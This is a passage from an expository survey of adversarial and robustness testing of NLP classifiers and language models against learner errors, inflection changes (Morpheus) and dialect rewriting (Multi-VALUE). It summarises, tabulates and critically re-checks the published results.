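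Random errors flipped between 2% (RoBERTa on QNLI) and 10% (ELMo on MRPC) of the labels that the models had got right. The searches did much more damage, as the success rates on MRPC show:

| Model | Random errors | Greedy | Beam | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 6.51% | 53.42% | 54.39% | 79.15% |
| ELMo | 9.99% | 60.84% | 61.49% | 81.14% |
| BERT | 3.69% | 31.25% | 31.81% | 59.01% |
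| RoBERTa | 3.04% | 20.45% | 20.73% | 38.93% |

On this task, beam search improved on greedy search by less than one percentage point. The genetic algorithm nearly doubled the success rates against BERT and RoBERTa while changing only slightly more words (for BERT, 8.8% compared with 8.0%). Greedy search therefore missed many damaging combinations of errors.

Each rate in the table covers the texts that one particular model had classified correctly, so the rows describe different sets of texts. To compare the models fairly, Yin and colleagues also calculated the greedy success rates on texts that all the models had got right:

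| Model | MRPC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| BERT | 22.1% | 30.0% |
| RoBERTa | 14.4% | 28.2% |

The models rank in the same order, but the rates are lower, presumably because texts that every model gets right tend to be easy.

Yin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is more robust because its developers trained it on about ten times as much text as BERT. The results on film reviews give this idea little support, since the genetic algorithm changed 56.4% of RoBERTa's correct labels and 59.9% of InferSent's, with the other two models in between. RoBERTa's advantage on MRPC may be specific to that task, or it may shrink as the search improves.

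The attacks succeeded more often when they inserted more errors. When Yin and colleagues raised the limit on changes from 15% to 45% for MNLI, the greedy search changed just under 20% of the words, and its average success rate reached about 70%.

The researchers also tested named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations. The attack altered only the words around the names. The score for this task, F1, combines the share of names the model found with the share of its marked names that were correct. Random errors lowered F1 by 2.5 to 3.3 points, and greedy search lowered it by 15.8 to 17.8.

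In their discussion, Yin and colleagues give the largest drop as 18.33 points, for beam search on ELMo, but their results table lists much larger drops for the genetic algorithm: 35.11 points for RoBERTa, 38.83 for BERT and 39.78 for ELMo. The table is more reliable, because the average drop of 17.5 points that they report for RoBERTa can be reproduced only by including the genetic algorithm's result. Their overall success rate of 29% for worst-case attacks on the other tasks is also too low. It matches the average of all the rates in the table, including those for random errors, but the three searches alone average about 39%.

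### How many of the errors were learners' errors?

Yin and colleagues counted the types of error in the successful greedy attacks. These are the shares for BERT:

| Error type | MRPC | MNLI | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 47% | 43% | 50% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Preposition | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Article | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Verb form | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| Noun number | 7% | 5% | 3% |
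| Word order | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Linking word | 3% | 3% | 5% |

They conclude that word choice is the most harmful type and agreement the second. But the counts also depend on how many options the search had for each type. A single noun or adjective could have ten synonyms, while a present-tense verb has only one other agreement form. Agreement may therefore be the more damaging of the two. Noun number also offers one alternative per word, usually by adding or removing an "s", yet it appeared much less often than agreement.

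The word-choice figures also weaken the claim that these attacks simulate learners, because the substitutes came from WordNet rather than the students' essays. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so some of the replacements don't fit the context. In one successful attack, "looking for the fern flower" became "seem at the fern flower". In another, "compared with" became "liken with". Learners' wrong word choices often have traceable causes, such as a similar word in their first language or two English words that share one translation.

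Yin and colleagues had access to the students' own word choices, and in a separate experiment they used 3,340 sentence pairs from NUCLE that differ by one wrongly chosen word. That is probably too few to supply substitutes for most of the vocabulary in film reviews and news, which may be why the researchers used WordNet instead.

Some successful changes did not introduce errors. One replaced "lots of fun" with "lots of merriment", which is odd but grammatical. Another changed "its ambitions far exceeding the abilities" to "its ambitions far exceed the abilities", which corrected a mistake in the original review.

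A tester has to rerun the attack without synonyms, or with substitutes that learners have actually used. Subtracting the word-choice errors would not give the success rate for the other seven types, because a search without synonyms would use different errors and might still flip many of the same labels.

The attacks changed the true label of some texts. Two of the researchers labelled 200 texts before and after greedy attacks on BERT, and their labels stayed the same for 87.5% of the MNLI examples and 88% of the film reviews. If the 88% figure held for all successful attacks on film reviews, the greedy attack's success rate against BERT on those reviews would fall from 33.5% to about 29.5%. This correction is modest, but the two judges were not independent.

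### Models can detect errors that mislead them

Yin and colleagues used probing to test whether these models fail because they can't recognise bad grammar. Probing means training a small classifier to detect a particular kind of information in a model's internal layers without changing the model. For each type of error, they took 10,000 sentences and inserted one or two errors into half of them. The classifier then had to decide which sentences contained an error.

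Averaged over the eight types, accuracy at the best layers was 84.3% for ELMo, 87.8% for BERT and 90.4% for RoBERTa. Accuracy was only about 65% at the input layer, which represents each word without its context, so most of the information came from how the models process words together.

The researchers did not give the small classifier the locations of the errors, but they could see which words it weighted most heavily. At the best layers, the top two words included the error in 79.3% of cases for BERT and 80.3% for RoBERTa. Agreement errors were among the easiest to detect, with accuracy of about 95% for both models. Word order errors were the hardest, at about 75%.

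Agreement errors were also the second most common type in the successful attacks on BERT. The model's layers thus contain enough information to detect an agreement error, but such an error can still help to flip the label. One explanation is that training on sentiment or paraphrase tasks never taught the model to use this information. The experiment can't confirm this, because Yin and colleagues probed the original models but attacked versions they had trained further for each task, and that training may have weakened the information.

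In another experiment, Yin and colleagues tested how an error affects the words around it. BERT can predict a hidden word from its context, so they hid words near real student errors and compared BERT's predictions with those for the corrected sentences. One student had written "these group of people" instead of "this group of people". The wrong determiner lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41 but hardly affected the next word. If an error can change how a model represents nearby words, an error next to an important sentiment word could do more damage than the same error elsewhere.

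*M-GATE* (2026), a test in several languages, found that recent language models are near chance when asked directly whether a sentence is correct. They missed real errors more often than they rejected correct sentences. This is compatible with the probing result, because *M-GATE* uses subtle mistakes that native speakers also make and scores the models' answers, whereas probing trains a separate classifier to find the information inside a model.

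### Newer sources of errors

NUCLE represents students at one university, and learners with different first languages make different errors. *RILEC* (2026) focuses on errors that Russian speakers carry over from Russian. It sorts them into five types:

| Type | Example | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Copied expression | "every of us" | Word-for-word translation |
| Synonym | "The distance can be overcame" | One Russian verb means both "overcome" and "cover" |
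| Tense | "In 1999 the share decreases" | Russian allows the present tense when describing past data |
| Transliteration | "cassa" for "cashier" | A Russian word in English letters |
| Word form | "$5 billions" | Russian requires the plural here |

The WordNet list lacks the synonym errors. A tester could allow "overcome" in place of "cover" because Russian speakers have a reason to confuse them, and forbid synonyms that no learner has been seen to use.

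Only about a third of the 18,830 sentences come from real essays, however. Programs generated the rest. The researchers trained a small language model, DistilGPT2, by rewarding it whenever a classifier found the intended error in its output. This worked for three error types but failed for tense and transliteration, where the model produced strings of random letters instead of plausible Russian borrowings. For those two types, the researchers used rules, such as finding sentences that contained a year and putting the verb in the present tense.

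They also asked three larger models to write new sentences with the same errors as a set of examples. An expert accepted 38 of 40 sentences from Claude 2, about half of those from Mistral and none from GPT-3.5, which failed to produce errors. The models were tested in 2024, and newer ones may do better. The generated part of the collection contains doubtful sentences, such as "She is receiving lots of funat emails." The 6,086 real sentences are a better starting point for a tester who needs plausible errors.

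The generated sentences were more useful for their original purpose, training a program to find such errors. The program's average F1 score on a test set of real essays rose from 55.66 with only real training data to 73.95 with all the data. This doesn't show that readers would mistake the generated errors for a learner's.

Other researchers use language models to rewrite whole texts. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate requests by Chinese users into English at four levels of skill. They could set the level separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning. The content setting is risky for testing a classifier, because a low level calls for less relevant and less developed ideas, which changes the meaning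 of the text as well as its wording.

For *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues had a language model draft phrases that beginners and intermediate learners might write, then edited the drafts to make them more natural. They worked with only four short instructions, and editing thousands of film reviews this way would take far longer.

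### Learner errors and large language models

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models chose from fixed answers, so they count as classifiers here. The researchers inserted article, preposition, verb and spelling errors in proportions taken from learner corpora. They chose the errors at random, so their results can be compared with Yin and colleagues' average-case test but not with the searches.

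On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models' accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points when errors affected 10% of the words, and by 2.9 to 4.6 points at 30%. These figures subtract the answers that the errors happened to correct from those they made wrong, whereas an attack success rate counts only the answers made wrong.

The errors did more harm when a misleading clue conflicted with the grammar. In one task, the model had to say whom a pronoun referred to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" is the housekeeper, although stereotypes suggest the carpenter. The Mistral model answered correctly, but when the sentence became "Trhe carpenter stopped the housekeeper and at help him", it chose the carpenter in eight of ten attempts. With the same errors but "her" instead of "him", it chose the housekeeper every time.

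This pattern held across all five models. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with errors in 30% of the words:

| Error type | Stereotype fits the right answer | Stereotype fits the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Spelling | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Verb | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Preposition | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| All four mixed | 4.8 | 9.8 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that errors make the grammar harder to follow, so the models rely more on stereotypes. Preposition errors may do the most harm because prepositions show how parts of a sentence relate. Similarly, if errors obscure the grammar of "not as funny as the trailer" in a film review, a model may give too much weight to "funny". A tester can check for this by scoring reviews with negation or comparison separately. An average over all reviews could hide the problem, as the MMLU results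 would have hidden the effect on pronouns.

The researchers did not ask people to judge the altered sentences, so some of the lost accuracy may come from sentences that humans would also find unclear. The inserted errors also leave out the unusual word order and phrasing that learners bring from their first languages.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, report much larger losses. They used *Trans-EnV* (2025), a system that rewrites standard English in the style of learners with a given level and first language. They chose the lowest level on the European scale and eight first languages. Before they added any typing errors, ChatGPT-5.2's score on MMLU fell from 85.7% with the original questions to 73.7% with the version imitating French speakers and 68.8% with the one imitating Arabic speakers.

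The results probably differ from those of Marcuzzi and colleagues more because of how the text was changed than because of which models were tested. Marcuzzi and colleagues altered individual words, whereas *Trans-EnV* also simplifies sentences and vocabulary. Simplification can remove details that a question needs. Liu and colleagues treated the rewritten questions as equivalent to the originals and kept the same answers. However, on a set of mathematics problems, all four of their models lost between 19 and 22 points, although some were much stronger than others. This may be because the rewriting made about a fifth of the problems impossible to answer. People would have to try the rewritten problems before anyone could attribute the whole loss to learner English.

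Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of written replies rather than label accuracy. Across 34 open models, a one-point rise on the four-point scales used to rate a user's English was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of reply quality. Spelling and grammar errors seldom carried over into the replies, but weak vocabulary and organisation did.

When testing a large language model, a tester must also decide whether to put errors in the text, the instruction or both. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that errors in the text made models rely more on stereotypes, while errors in the instruction alone usually did not. Schmidtová and colleagues, who altered only the instruction, found that misspellings lowered translation quality, mainly because the models followed the instruction less well and, for example, added unwanted text to a translation. Learner-like phrasing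 made little difference, and the choice of instruction affected quality more than most of the errors in it.

For most classifiers, the operator writes the instruction and the learner writes only the text to be classified, so a test of how the system treats learners should leave the instruction unchanged. A tester who alters it should count replies with no usable label separately from wrong labels. Otherwise, failures to follow the output format will be counted as misclassified reviews.

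## Changing word endings

Many learner errors and dialect features involve inflections, the forms of a word that mark tense, number, person or degree. A learner may write "he walk", a speaker of African American English may say "they seen it", and a speaker of Singapore's colloquial English may say "He want to see how we talk". People usually understand such sentences easily because the base word and its place in the sentence stay the same. Tan and colleagues built Morpheus, which uses a search to choose inflections, to test whether language models handle the resulting sentences as well as people do.

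### How the search works

Morpheus tries to raise the model's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one. For a classifier the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.94 gives a loss of 0.06, and a probability of 0.43 gives a loss of 0.84. The ideal result would be the allowed version with the highest loss. Morpheus looks for it one word at a time:

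1. Split the text into words and label each word's part of speech.
2. Go to the first noun, verb or adjective and list its other inflections.
3. Put each of these into the sentence and query the model.
4. Keep the form that raises the loss most, or the original word if none raises it.
5. Move to the next noun, verb or adjective, leaving the earlier changes in place.

In step 2, the program lists only forms of the same part of speech as the original word. "Duck" is a noun in "There's a jumping duck", so the program may try "ducks" but not "ducked". When Tan and colleagues removed this restriction, scores on question answering fell by a further 10% of the original score, but the researchers attribute this further drop to changes in meaning. The restriction uses broad classes, so a tester still has to separately forbid changes such as "I like" to "I liked".

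The search stops as soon as the model fails completely, which for a classifier would mean a wrong label. This saves queries and leaves the rest of the text unaltered. If the model has not failed by the last word, Morpheus goes through the sentence again in reverse order, which gives the greedy search a second chance to find a combination it missed. The algorithm does not limit the number of changed words, so a sentence may end up full of errors if the model withstands many changes.

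Morpheus doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs a score that responds to small changes. Tan and colleagues warn against measures that stay at their maximum for most changes and then suddenly drop, because they can't guide the search. A service that returns only a label has the same drawback, so the original method suits classifiers that also return probabilities.

### Why the search takes the words in turn

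For five words with four forms each, Morpheus tries 15 alternatives instead of all 1,024 combinations, and the reverse pass adds at most 15 more. The saving is smaller in many real sentences because English nouns usually have only two forms, while regular verbs have four.

The program could also test each word separately in the original sentence and then combine the winning forms. A computer could run all those tests at once, so this parallel method would be faster. However, it can't detect how two changes affect each other. Take the review "The jokes land every time", and suppose a classifier gives these (invented) probabilities for "positive":

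| Verb form | With "jokes" | With "joke" |
|---|---|---|
| "land" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "lands" | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| "landed" | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| "landing" | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In "The jokes land every time", the parallel method picks "joke" as the more damaging noun while the verb is still "land", and "lands" as the most damaging verb while the noun is still "jokes". Combining them gives "The joke lands every time", which is correct standard English and slightly raises the classifier's confidence. The sequential search first changes "jokes" to "joke", then tries the verb forms with "joke" and chooses "landing", which lowers the probability to 0.66. Starting with the verb would produce "The jokes lands every time" at 0.78, so the result also depends on the order.

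Tan and colleagues compared both methods on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole spans of words. On answerable questions, the sequential search lowered its score from 88.52 to 69.47, and the parallel method lowered it to 74.38. For translation the difference was negligible: the sequential search lowered the score from 43.16 to 20.57, and the parallel method lowered it to 20.85.

### Damage to question answering and translation

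The original experiments covered question answering and translation, so their scores are not success rates against text classifiers. For question answering, the model receives a question and a Wikipedia passage, and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. The F1 score measures how well the marked words match the correct answer. The BLEU score measures how much the model's translation overlaps with a human translation. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

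For comparison, Tan and colleagues also gave every noun, verb and adjective a random inflection. This baseline shows how much of the damage depends on the search. It is not an average-case test, because real writers don't choose word endings at random and get most of them right.

| Model and task | Original | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, questions with an answer (F1) | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 |
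| BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1, same questions (F1) | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, same questions (F1) | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| ConvS2S, English to French (BLEU) | 40.83 | 27.72 | 17.31 |
| Transformer-big, English to French (BLEU) | 43.16 | 30.41 | 20.57 |

BiDAF is an older system, used here with word representations that stay the same in every sentence. SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 are two versions of a collection of questions and answers.

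Morpheus lowered the second BERT model's score by 23.7 points, more than three times the drop from random inflections. The random baseline tries to change every eligible word, while Morpheus stops early and keeps only harmful changes. The larger drop is therefore probably due to which endings Morpheus chooses, not how many it changes.

In translation, random inflections alone caused more than half of the damage. Part of that loss may not be the model's fault. If "struck" becomes "strikes", a faithful French translation will use the present tense and no longer match the reference, which lowers the BLEU score. (The paper also reports a fall of 56.25% for Transformer-big, but its own scores give 52.3%.)

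Some failures were much worse than a wrong tense. In a sentence about an air strike on a Syrian port, Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News". Transformer-big then produced a French sentence about President Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of Congo. When given the altered versions of about 1.4% of the test sentences, the model returned the English text instead of a translation.

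### The drift towards "no answer"

The two BERT models in the table were tested on the same questions, but the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost more than twice as many points. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage. SQuAD 2.0 adds 50,000 questions that have none, so a model trained on it must also learn when to reply "no answer". BERT gave the correct answer, 2018, to "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" After Morpheus changed three of the words, BERT replied "no answer".

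Tan and colleagues conclude that inflection errors push SQuAD 2.0 models towards "no answer". BERT's loss of only 14.3 points on the full set of questions is consistent with this, because "no answer" is the correct reply to many of them.

They offered a conjecture to explain the drift and left testing it to future work. They picture each possible answer as a region in the space where the model represents questions. In a SQuAD 1.1 model these regions border one another, so a slightly altered question usually stays in the right one. A SQuAD 2.0 model also needs to represent "no answer", which may shrink the other regions and fill the gaps between them. A small change can then push a question into the "no answer" region.

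Whatever the cause, the same thing could happen with any classifier that has a catch-all label such as "neutral" or "unclear". A tester can check by counting how often the altered texts receive each wrong label. If most of them move to the catch-all label, the overall success rate doesn't show that some writers would get no useful result while others would.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't query the target many times might prepare texts on another model and hope that they also mislead the target. Tan and colleagues tested this by giving each model questions that Morpheus had altered to mislead a different model. They published a selection of the results, and the next table shows how many F1 points each model lost on answerable questions.

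| Model under test | Random inflections | Examples made for another model | Examples made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 4.7 | 7.3 | 24.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 to 5.7 | 10.4 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 to 3.2 | 9.0 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 to 11.5 | 23.7 |
| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 to 10.6 | 19.1 |

Examples borrowed from another model did more harm than random inflections in every case, so the models share some weaknesses. The borrowed examples did much less harm than examples made for the model itself, usually less than half as much. Tan and colleagues suggest that each model divides up the possible answers a little differently, but this is also a conjecture.

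A fixed set of altered texts lets testers compare models with little computation, but it will underestimate the worst case for any model that the search didn't target. A new version of a classifier may look more robust than the old one only because the test set was built from the old version's mistakes. Testers need to run the search again on the new version before they can call it an improvement.

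### Text classifiers and later tools

The same research group later used Morpheus on a classification task. *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about a defence that separates base words from their endings, but it also reports an attack on a version of BERT trained for MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 83.44% to 58.70%, and from 83.59% to 59.75% on pairs from kinds of writing absent from its training data. If the attack left the model's existing mistakes alone, its success rates were about 30% and 29%.

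Those rates may be too high, because word endings can decide the correct label in this task. "He sold the cars" implies that he sold more than one car, but "He sold the car" does not. If a search changes "cars" to "car" and the model changes its label, the new label is correct. This is less of a risk with film reviews, because changing a plural to a singular rarely affects whether a review is favourable.

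Random changes of this kind harm classifiers far less. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) made at most one change to each text, either swapping a verb's singular and plural forms so that it was wrong or switching the verb between present and past tense. They tested four models on film reviews and on sorting questions by the type of answer they call for.

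| Model | Film reviews | Wrong verb number | Other tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2 | 88.2 | 90.1 |
| RoBERTa | 94.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| XLNet | 93.1 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| ELMo | 87.6 | 84.6 | 82.9 |

Losses on the question task were smaller, between 1.2 and 3.7 points. Twenty people judged a sample of altered texts and found 94% of them understandable and unchanged in meaning, although that sample also included misspellings and repeated words. A loss of two to five points from a single verb is still substantial for a writer who makes that error in every review.

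*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) is a library of 117 ways to alter text, including random inflection changes. At the time, it supported average-case testing, and worst-case testing was still planned. *FLUKE* (2025), a newer set of robustness tests, instead replaces simple words with derived ones, which have a prefix or suffix that makes a new word. It tests Singapore English by rewriting the whole sentence.

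These classifier results come from models of 2018 to 2020, so they can't show how well a current large language model would withstand the search. When Marcuzzi and colleagues gave five newer models text with random verb errors, accuracy fell, particularly where a stereotype pointed to the wrong answer. A search over the same verbs would do at least as much damage, but how much has to be measured on each model.

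TextAttack, the library for running attacks, includes a version of Morpheus, but it differs from the published algorithm. It is set up to lower a BLEU score, so a tester has to give it a new goal before using it to attack a classifier. It never changes stopwords such as "are", so it can't produce "The actors is wonderful". It also lacks the second pass, because it uses a general-purpose greedy search and never changes the same word twice.

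A comment in the code that generates the inflections describes another problem. The library's part-of-speech labels no longer matched the ones this code expected, and without a correction the program would find no alternatives for ordinary words and give no warning. The attack would then fail on almost every text, making the classifier look extremely robust. Before trusting a low success rate from TextAttack or any similar tool, a tester should check how many alternatives the program tried and read some of the altered texts.

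### What readers made of the altered sentences

To find out whether people could have written such sentences, Tan and colleagues randomly sampled 130 altered examples from each of two datasets, one for question answering and one for translation. They sampled only from examples that had lowered a model's score by more than 50 F1 points or 15 BLEU points. For each example, three paid raters chose whether a native speaker, an experienced second-language speaker, a beginner or no human could have written it, and rated how likely it was to mean the same as the original.

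Raters in one group could have any language background. The other group consisted of native speakers of US English, whom the researchers selected with a survey and a fluency test.

| Likely writer | Questions, US native raters | Questions, unrestricted raters | News, US native raters | News, unrestricted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 11.58% | 22.82% | 25.64% | 32.56% |
| Second-language speaker | 42.82% | 53.58% | 42.30% | 52.82% |
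| Beginner | 31.79% | 17.17% | 23.33% | 10.25% |
| No human | 13.84% | 6.41% | 8.71% | 4.35% |

The native speakers were about twice as likely as the unrestricted group to say that no human had written a sentence. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers know more kinds of learner error and are more willing to believe that a person could make an unfamiliar one. They may also recognise errors made by people who share their first language. Tan and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and the unrestricted group may have included native speakers.

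Most raters in both groups thought the meaning had stayed the same. For the questions, 84% of the native speakers' ratings and 93% of the unrestricted group's were at least "somewhat likely". Without the "somewhat likely" ratings, the figures drop to 73% and 70%, so the unrestricted group's higher total came from weak agreement.

However, the raters saw the original sentence next to the altered one, and the questions prompted them to think of second-language speakers. Tan and colleagues chose that wording deliberately, and they argue that seeing the original makes impossible errors easier to spot. The study also had no sentences by real learners for comparison, so some of the 13.84% may reflect the raters' general suspicion.

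If a test is meant to represent a particular group of writers, the "beginner" row matters more to the tester than the "no human" row. Tan and colleagues defined a beginner as someone who has just started learning English. Nearly half of the native speakers' ratings for the questions were either "beginner" or "no human", so a large share of these sentences would poorly represent university students' writing, even though most pass as human.

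Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible examples. A tester imitating learner English could remove "am" and "been" from the list of alternatives, which would probably make the output much more believable. Removing them from a dialect test needs more care, because African American English has its own uses of "been".

### Errors that harm models and errors that learners make

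Tan and colleagues concede that Morpheus selects errors by how much they harm a model's performance, not by how often learners make them. They compared the inflections in the altered SQuAD questions with those in the originals. The proportions differed most for singular nouns, plural nouns and verbs ending in "-ing", and plural nouns and "-ing" verbs were uncommon in the original data. Tan and colleagues suspect that the models fail when an ending appears in a context where it was rare during training. If so, the errors Morpheus selects mainly reflect gaps in the training data, and it would select different ones for a model trained on other texts.

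The resulting collection of errors therefore can't show how often a learner would be misunderstood. Tan and colleagues used the proportions to generate extra training examples, which is better suited to defending against Morpheus than to modelling learners' writing. They proposed modelling the errors of learners and dialect speakers directly in later work.

A tester can partly address the problem by changing step 2 of the algorithm to offer only substitutions found in the learners' corrected essays. If those learners often write "he walk" but hardly ever "to returned", the search would be allowed to use only the first error. Running the random baseline with the same substitutions and the same cap on changes would then show how much the damage depends on a search choosing the errors.

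## Applying the grammar rules of English dialects

Corrected essays show which errors learners make, so a tester can use them to keep a search realistic. Dialect features are not errors, so a dialect test needs a record of which features each dialect uses. The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), compiled by linguists, rates how common 235 grammatical features are in more than 70 varieties. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a program of the same name that uses rules for 189 of these features to rewrite standard English automatically and can imitate 50 dialects.

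### How a rule rewrites a sentence

The program first parses the sentence to find which words depend on which. It then applies rules that each find and edit one grammatical pattern. The table applies three rules in turn to "The actors are good and the film doesn't have a dull scene." *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program for African American English that includes all three.

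| Rule | Pattern | Sentence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the auxiliary or linking verb | "Is" or "are" where the dialect allows speakers to omit it | "The actors good and the film doesn't have a dull scene." |
| Negative concord | A negated verb with an indefinite object | "The actors good and the film doesn't have no dull scene." |
| Uninflected verb | A present-tense verb with a third-person ending | "The actors good and the film don't have no dull scene." |

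The patterns prevent many mistakes that a simple search-and-replace would make. For example, deleting every "are" would remove some that the dialect requires. The second rule changes "a dull scene" but would leave "the charm of the book" alone, because that object is definite.

Some rules reorder the sentence. Singapore English, for example, has a passive formed with "give". The rule for it puts the subject first, followed by "give", whoever performed the action, and the plain verb, so "The film was panned by the critics" becomes "The film give the critics pan."

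Rules can also affect one another. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is always studying." Dropping "is" produces "She always studying", but applying the full set of rules for African American English produces "She always be studying", where "be" marks a habit.

A program can't apply every feature in the catalogue. For example, some varieties have different pronouns for groups of two, three or more people, and the size of the group may not be clear from the sentence. Multi-VALUE covers 86.6% of a dialect's documented features on average, and at least 80% for every dialect.

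### Frequencies define a dialect

Most features occur in several dialects, so a dialect is distinguished by which features it has and how common they are. Multi-VALUE converts each eWAVE rating into a probability. It applies features rated "pervasive or obligatory" at every opportunity, those rated neither pervasive nor rare at 60% of opportunities, and rare ones at 30%. It never applies absent or unrated features. The "give" passive, for example, has a probability of 100% in Singapore English, 30% in Philippine English and zero in African American English.

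A dialect profile is the full list of these probabilities. Suppose a profile gives the three rules in the table probabilities of 100%, 60% and 30% (invented figures). The program will always write "The actors good", but the rest of the sentence can come out in four ways:

| Second half of the sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| "the film doesn't have a dull scene" | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% |
| "the film doesn't have no dull scene" | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
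| "the film don't have a dull scene" | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |
| "the film don't have no dull scene" | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% |

This method tends to exaggerate dialects. The top rating covers both features that speakers must use and features that are very common, and the program applies both every time. It also treats the features as independent, although a speaker who uses one may be much more likely to use another.

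### Who checked the rules

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 people online and used a short survey to confirm which dialect each one spoke. They read about 19,000 pairs of standard and rewritten sentences and marked any change that sounded ungrammatical in their own dialect. By majority vote, 55 rules were 100% accurate, and all were more than 81% accurate.

Those figures cover only 92 of the 189 rules, the ones for which the researchers had judgments on at least five different sentences. With only five sentences, a rule that is right 55% of the time would still pass on all five about once in 20 attempts.

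The annotators were also unevenly spread across dialects:

| Dialect | Annotators |
|---|---|
| Chicano English | 29 |
| Colloquial American English | 13 |
| Indian English | 11 |
| Appalachian English | 4 |
| Aboriginal English | 4 |
| North of England | 3 |
| Ozark English | 3 |
| Southeast American enclave dialects | 3 |
| Urban African American English | 1 |
| Black South African English | 1 |

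A majority vote isn't possible with one annotator, and three are too few to show how much speakers differ by age or region. The other 40 dialects had no annotators. Singapore English is one of them, yet the paper counts 52 of its features as validated, presumably because speakers of other dialects had approved the same rules. But a rule that works in Indian English may be wrong for Singapore English.

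Although African American English had only one annotator, *VALUE* had already tested similar rules with speakers in Atlanta, which strengthens the evidence. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. A majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. The speakers disagreed most about what would be awkward to say in certain company, so the researchers added a separate question about social acceptability. Some speakers also disliked "dey", a spelling of "there are" that the researchers had taken from the linguistics literature.

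Rules that work well alone can produce a bad sentence when combined. In a separate check of rewritten questions, accuracy was 82.7% for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English, which Ziems and colleagues attribute to the larger number of features in Indian English. For example, if each change is right 90% of the time, a question with four changes is entirely right 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

### Losses by dialect

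Ziems and colleagues used the program to test models on answering questions in a conversation, turning questions into database queries, and translating text. The table shows one model for each task. Higher scores are better, but the three columns use different measures.

| Dialect | Conversation (RoBERTa) | Database queries (T5-3B) | English to German (NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
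| Standard American | 81.8 | 75.6 | 42.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 73.4 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| African American | 76.6 | 66.9 | 34.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 66.5 | 29.4 |
| Singapore | 68.8 | 64.9 | 25.3 |

The dialects rank in the same order on every task. Chicano English has few features that differ from standard American English, so its small losses are no surprise. Singapore English has many, and an inspection of errors on the conversation task suggested that two of them, dropped prepositions and relative clauses marked with "one", did much of the damage there. (For that task, the paper reports a loss of 18.9% for Singapore English, but it divides by the lower score. Measured against the original score, the loss is 15.9%.)

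The earlier *VALUE* study is more relevant to text classifiers because it includes film reviews. RoBERTa labelled 94.6% of the standard reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% when the program changed only the grammar, and to 92.4% when it also replaced words. Accuracy was 92.0% on a smaller set that dialect speakers had approved or rewritten. These losses are similar to those from random learner errors and far smaller than those from an adversarial search.

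The researchers also applied dialect features one at a time to sentence pairs from MNLI and measured the share of RoBERTa's correct labels that each feature flipped. This share is the success rate of an attack limited to that one change.

| Feature | Labels flipped | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion ("Don't nobody like it") | 9.1% | 11 |
| Negative concord | 6.9% | 625 |
| Vocabulary | 5.9% | 4,902 |
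| Relative clause without "who" or "that" | 5.9% | 324 |
| Dropped auxiliary | 4.2% | 1,477 |
| "Been" and "done" as tense markers | 3.1% | 457 |
| Uninflected verb | 2.9% | 1,526 |

The figure for negative inversion comes from a single error, so the result for negative concord is more reliable. Negative concord most often caused the model to label two unrelated sentences as contradictory. A sentiment classifier that treats each negative word as a sign of criticism could fail in a similar way.

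### From a stress test to a search

Multi-VALUE takes its changes from the dialect's profile without querying the model under test, so it includes changes whether or not they harm the model's performance. A search would keep only the harmful ones.

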